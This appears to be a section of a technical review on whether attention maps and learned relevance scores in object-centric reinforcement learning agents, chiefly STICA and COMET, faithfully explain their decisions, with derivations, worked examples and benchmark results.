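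### Whether maps help people

Even a faithful map may not help the person looking at it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people and a network that identified birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps, made with a different method for each group, and three saw other kinds of explanation. Everyone then predicted which images the network would identify correctly.

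The groups given heat maps did not do significantly better than the group given no explanation. People did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. They rated both above 7 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, while no type of heat map scored above 2.1.

The experiment doesn't support a title this broad, because none of the five methods used a transformer's attention weights. Akula and Zhu also relied on earlier work for the claim that heat maps are faithful for image classifiers, and didn't check it for their own network. Predicting whether a bird classifier is right is also quite different from predicting where a robot arm will go. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a more relevant task, in which non-experts try to identify what led an agent to do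 something unwanted. A similar study for SOLD could show people the scene with or without the attention map and ask which object they would have to move to make the arm change course.

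## Agents that scale attention by learned relevance scores

Researchers can try to build an agent whose attention weights are easier to trust, instead of testing its attention map after training. STICA and COMET both scale the attention to each slot by a learned relevance score between 0 and 1. If the scores of irrelevant slots fell to zero, a dark slot on the map would be one that the output token could not read.

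### Deriving the rule

Nishimoto and Matsubara start from a matrix that sets which kinds of token may read from which. Its rows and columns stand for the output token, the relevant slots and the irrelevant slots, in that order:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row lets the output token attend to itself and to relevant slots. The other two rows let each slot attend only to slots of its own kind, relevant or irrelevant.

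The agent doesn't know in advance which slots are relevant, so a small network gives each slot $k$ a score $p_k$, which Nishimoto and Matsubara interpret as the probability that the slot is relevant. A second matrix, $W$, has the row $(1,0,0)$ for the output token and the row $(0,\,p_k,\,1-p_k)$ for each slot. The product $WGW^{\top}$ then contains one factor for every pair of tokens. When the output token reads from slot $j$, the factor is

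$$(1,0,0)\,G\,(0,\,p_j,\,1-p_j)^{\top}=p_j,$$

and when slot $i$ reads from slot $j$, it is

$$(0,\,p_i,\,1-p_i)\,G\,(0,\,p_j,\,1-p_j)^{\top}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

The second factor is large when both scores are high or both are low. The output token's factor for itself is 1, and a slot's factor for the output token is 0, so slots never read from it. STICA multiplies the ordinary attention weights by these factors and divides each row by its new total.

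Take an output token that attends to itself and to three slots, which hold a button, an obstacle and the horizon:

| | Output token | Button | Obstacle | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before scaling | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Factor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Weight after dividing by 0.63 | 0.317 | 0.429 | 0.238 | 0.016 |

Because of the division, only the ratios between factors matter. If all three slots had a score of 0.05, their weights would stay in the same proportions, and the output token's weight on itself would be 0.83.

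The rule has a simpler equivalent form. If $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax, the output token's final weight on slot $j$ is

$$\frac{p_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{s_l}}=\text{softmax}(s+\ln p)_j,$$

with $p=1$ for the output token itself. A relevance score therefore works much like SOLD's recency bias, as an amount subtracted before the softmax. A score of 0.05 subtracts about 3.0, and the network can cancel this by learning a higher $s_j$. Suppose the weights before scaling were 0.85 for the horizon and 0.05 for everything else. The horizon would end up with 0.26, more than the obstacle's 0.15, despite having the lowest relevance score. A picture that prints only relevance scores, as COMET's figures do, therefore leaves out half of what determines the weight.

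### What a low score rules out

A relevance score of exactly 0 removes the direct link from the slot to the output token in every head and layer, whatever the attention scores are. Information from that slot can still reach the output token indirectly, because another slot $i$ can attend to it with a factor of $1-p_i$ and pass the information on. The irrelevant slots are completely cut off only if every slot's relevance score is exactly 0 or 1.

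With intermediate scores, the horizon can contribute more through the obstacle's slot than it does directly. The obstacle's score of 0.5 gives the same factor of 0.5 for every slot it reads from, and normalization cancels this shared factor, so the obstacle's slot can read from the horizon as if there were no scaling. If it divides its attention equally among the three slots in the previous layer, the horizon receives a third. Ignoring residual connections, the route through the obstacle then has a weight of $0.238\times0.333\approx0.079$, five times the horizon's direct weight of 0.016. STICA's policy and value networks have ten layers each, which allows many such indirect routes.

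An object's score of zero in the current scene doesn't establish that the decision would stay the same if the object changed. Each score depends on what its slot contains, and a change in one score changes the weights of all the other slots. Suppose a yellow button has a score of exactly 0 and then turns green, which makes it the new target. Its score could rise to 0.9, and the agent could turn towards it.

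A more extreme version of this problem affects explanation methods in which one network selects the important inputs and another makes a prediction from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks are trained together, the selection can encode the prediction. For example, in the push task, a score network could give the goal marker a high score whenever the arm should move left and the table a high score whenever it should move right. The policy could then choose the direction from which slot had the high score, without using the position of either object. STICA appears to score each slot from its own content, which limits how much its scores can encode in this way. COMET's scores could encode more, because its slots have already exchanged information before they are scored. There is no evidence that either agent does this.

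### Does training push scores to zero?

Neither agent's training objective directly rewards low scores. STICA's world model learns to reconstruct images and to predict slots, rewards and the ends of episodes. Its policy learns to favour actions that turned out better than the value network expected. The agent that STICA extends, TWM, has one further term for the policy, which Robine, Höftmann and colleagues describe in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023):

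$$\max\left(0,\;\Gamma-\frac{H(\pi)}{\ln m}\right)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over $m$ actions, and $\Gamma$ is a threshold. The term keeps the agent from becoming too certain of its actions and is unrelated to how many slots the agent reads. COMET's main loss has four terms, for the next slots, the reward, the policy and the value.

A slot's relevance score therefore falls only if reading less from that slot improves the actions or the predictions. A useless but harmless slot, such as one for the horizon, could keep a moderate relevance score, because the network can also ignore it by giving it a low attention score or a short value vector. Exact zeros are unlikely in any case, because networks usually produce numbers between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, which approaches zero without reaching it.

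Other researchers have trained models to use fewer attention links. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes SPARTAN, an object-centric world model that Lei and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its training penalises the number of attention links in use while requiring it to predict as well as a model without the penalty. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which applies the same approach to language models, explains that penalising ordinary softmax weights makes them small, but small weights still let information through. SPARTAN instead uses a form of "hard" attention that can switch a link off completely.

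SPARTAN is a world model, so its links describe predictions, not decisions. A slot-based actor trained in the same way would come closer to showing that a dark slot did not affect the decision. However, in experiments on text classifiers, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that sparse attention could help identify influential internal vectors but not a small set of influential words. Similarly, if slots had mixed before the attention layer, attention with exact zeros could help identify the influential slots without identifying the influential objects.

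### STICA's results

Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA mainly on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with first-person images. In the Goal tasks, the agent must reach a green cylinder. In the Button tasks, it must press a green button among yellow ones while purple cubes move around. The agent controls either a simple "Point" robot or a two-wheeled "Car". Level 2 has more objects than level 1. The table gives the average total reward per episode over three training runs.

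| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 13.63 | 19.13 | 9.89 | 8.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 8.87 | 6.50 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.09 | 16.32 | 16.89 | 2.57 |
| CarGoal2 | 18.27 | 15.30 | 17.25 | 1.24 |
| PointButton1 | 11.52 | 4.01 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| PointButton2 | 5.97 | 4.16 | 0.23 | 4.84 |
| CarButton1 | 9.65 | 5.20 | 3.79 | 1.90 |
| CarButton2 | 9.25 | 3.87 | 7.40 | 0.48 |
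| **Average** | 12.38 | 10.20 | 8.39 | 3.73 |

STICA's advantage over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the Button tasks, where it averages 9.1 and DreamerV3 averages 4.3. On the Goal tasks, DreamerV3 is slightly ahead, at 16.1 against 15.7. The conference version by Nishimoto and Matsubara lists STICA's overall average as 11.90, but the eight scores average 12.38.

They also tested STICA on three tasks from a benchmark with simpler scenes. It succeeded 73.7 percent of the time at reaching a target among distractors, compared with 72.7 percent for the best competing agent. The success rates were 33.3 and 15.6 percent for pushing an object to a goal, and 86.7 and 77.2 percent for touching a target with a robot finger.

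Nishimoto and Matsubara tested what the scaling contributes by training versions of STICA without it on PointButton1 and CarButton1, and performance dropped substantially. Removing the separate background vector instead had a modest effect. These comparisons are reported as learning curves on only two tasks, but they are reasonable evidence that the scaling helps the agent learn.

The scaling also changes the attention maps. In full STICA, the policy network attends mostly to the target and a little to other objects, while the value network attends almost exclusively to the target. Without the scaling, both networks spread their attention over many objects. In one scene, the unscaled policy attended to two spare slots that held the horizon, but the scaled policy did not. Removing the background vector blurred the maps even more than removing the scaling did.

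Nishimoto and Matsubara conclude that the scaling helps STICA focus on the objects that matter. That may be true, but a sharper attention map doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's decision more faithfully. Part of the sharpening comes from the scaling arithmetic itself. In the worked example, the horizon's weight fell from 0.2 to 0.016 without any change in the slots, and a value vector about 13 times as long would restore the horizon's contribution.

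The unscaled agent also performs worse, perhaps because its decisions depend on objects that don't matter. If so, its blurred map accurately shows what a worse policy relies on. Telling these possibilities apart would require changing the horizon's slot in both agents and comparing the effects with the weights on each map. A simpler check on STICA alone would be to remove every slot with a score below, say, 0.1 from all layers and see whether the action changes. Nishimoto and Matsubara report neither test.

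The value network's map seems to leave out objects that should affect its output. The value is an estimate of all future reward, and after the agent presses the green button, one of the yellow buttons becomes the next target. The estimate should therefore depend on the positions of the yellow buttons and on a purple cube that blocks the way. Either the value network ignores these objects, or it depends on them in a way that the map doesn't show. It may well ignore them, since a rough estimate can be enough for learning.

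### Scores after the slots have mixed

COMET applies the same scaling rule in its policy and value networks, but only after its backbone, a two-layer transformer, has mixed the slots without using relevance scores. A low score therefore limits the policy's attention to the blue cube's vector, but the green cube's vector may already contain the blue cube's position.

The policy and value networks themselves have only one layer each. Within that layer, the output token reads the slot vectors before they can exchange information, so the slot-to-slot factors have no effect on the output. The detour through the obstacle that was possible in STICA is therefore impossible here. A score of exactly 0 for a slot vector would stop the policy from reading it, although information about the object could still arrive through the other vectors.

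COMET's tree search gives slots further ways to affect the decision. Each simulated step has its own scores, but the published figures show scores only for real frames. COMET doesn't use relevance scores to predict rewards or future slots. To predict a reward, it combines the proposed action with each slot, passes the results through the backbone and adds them up. The yellow cube could therefore have a low score in both the policy and value networks and still change the predicted reward in a way that makes the search avoid a path.

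The search also shapes what the policy's scores mean. COMET trains the policy to match the proportions

$$p(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}},$$

where $N(a)$ is how often the search tried action $a$ from the current state, and $T$ is 0.25. If the 50 simulations tried three actions 30, 15 and 5 times, the targets would be about 94, 6 and 0.1 percent. The policy's scores therefore reflect what helps to predict the outcome of the search, which need not be what the search relied on.

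### The odd-one-out tasks

Nishimoto and Matsubara left out two odd-one-out tasks from the benchmark with simpler scenes because the tasks "are not aligned with the motivation" behind the scaling. In Object Comparison, the agent has to find the only object without a duplicate, and in Property Comparison, the only object with a certain colour or shape. Yoon, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the tasks in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explain that the agent has to compare every object with every other.

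The scaling rule hinders such comparisons if the target has a high score and the distractors have low ones. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the factor between the target and a distractor is 0.095, while the factor between two distractors is 0.905. STICA could avoid this by giving every object a high score, but then the scores would no longer distinguish the target from the distractors.

COMET still learns both tasks faster than competing agents and reaches higher final success rates, probably because its backbone can compare the objects before any scaling. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an agent without a world model on slots from SLATE, a slot encoder that COMET also uses for these tasks. When a transformer let the slots interact, the agent succeeded 97.9 percent of the time on Object Comparison and 98.0 percent on Property Comparison. With a plain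 feed-forward network, it succeeded 23.8 and 22.9 percent of the time.

So the encoder doesn't seem to label the odd object in an easily usable form, and the comparison has to happen later. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the plain network also failed at pushing an object, with a success rate of 3 percent. But if the backbone makes the comparison, the distractors can have scores near zero even though their colours determined which object became the target.

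### COMET's other results and its score maps

Vakhitov and colleagues tested COMET on eight tasks: the two comparison tasks, three others from the same benchmark, two with robot arms and a shooting game. They compared it with UniZero, a tree-search agent without slots, and with slot-based agents, including SOLD on the three tasks with continuous movements. They divided each task's result by a reference value, such as a success rate of 100 percent, and averaged the scores across tasks. COMET had the highest average early in training.

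COMET did only about as well as its competitors in the shooting game Defend the Line and in Object Interaction, where the agent pushes one square among others. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that most objects matter in the shooting game, so there is little to filter out, and that pushing involves longer chains of cause and effect than the scaling can capture. OCDreamer, a slot-based version of Dreamer, did better than COMET on Block Lifting and Cube Pushing. Vakhitov and colleagues don't report a version of COMET without the scaling, so it's unclear from the results how much the scaling contributed.

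Their appendix shows the policy and value scores for one sequence per task. The table summarises their descriptions.

| Task | Policy scores | Value scores |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | Agent highest at most steps | Agent highest at every step |
| Object Interaction | No pattern described | Agent and target generally high, but a background slot scores higher near the end |
| Object Comparison | Target highest at most steps, some other objects above the agent | Target highest at most steps, some other objects above the agent |
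| Property Comparison | Target highest at most steps | Agent and target wrongly scored relative to other objects |
| Object Reaching | Target and parts of the robot highest | No pattern described |
| Block Lifting, Cube Pushing | Target and robot highest at most steps | Target and robot highest at most steps |
| Defend the Line | All objects high, and a background slot as well | All objects high, and a background slot as well |

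Vakhitov and colleagues are unusually open about the cases where the scores look wrong. However, they judge the scores by which objects ought to matter, which tests only whether the scores are plausible. A high score for a background slot is accurate if the value network does read useful information from it, and the slot could easily contain such information after the backbone has mixed the slots. Property Comparison is the most interesting case because COMET does well on the task even though the value scores look wrong.

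Plausible scores raise the same problem. In Object Goal, touching a distractor ends the episode without a reward, so a good policy must avoid them. Vakhitov and colleagues nevertheless attribute COMET's success on such tasks partly to its scoring relevant objects higher than distractors. An agent that ignored the distractors would run into them. Their positions probably still affect the agent's movement, whether through the backbone, the search or the small weights they receive.

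The captions in the appendix describe each score as the probability that an object is causally relevant. The main text describes the scores more cautiously, as "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects". Nishimoto and Matsubara similarly write that they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, not causality in the sense of causal inference. Even as relevance weights, the scores need careful interpretation, because training doesn't fix their absolute size. If a network halved a slot's relevance score, say from 0.8 to 0.4, and added 0.69 to the slot's attention score in every head, the slot's weight and the agent's decisions would stay the same.
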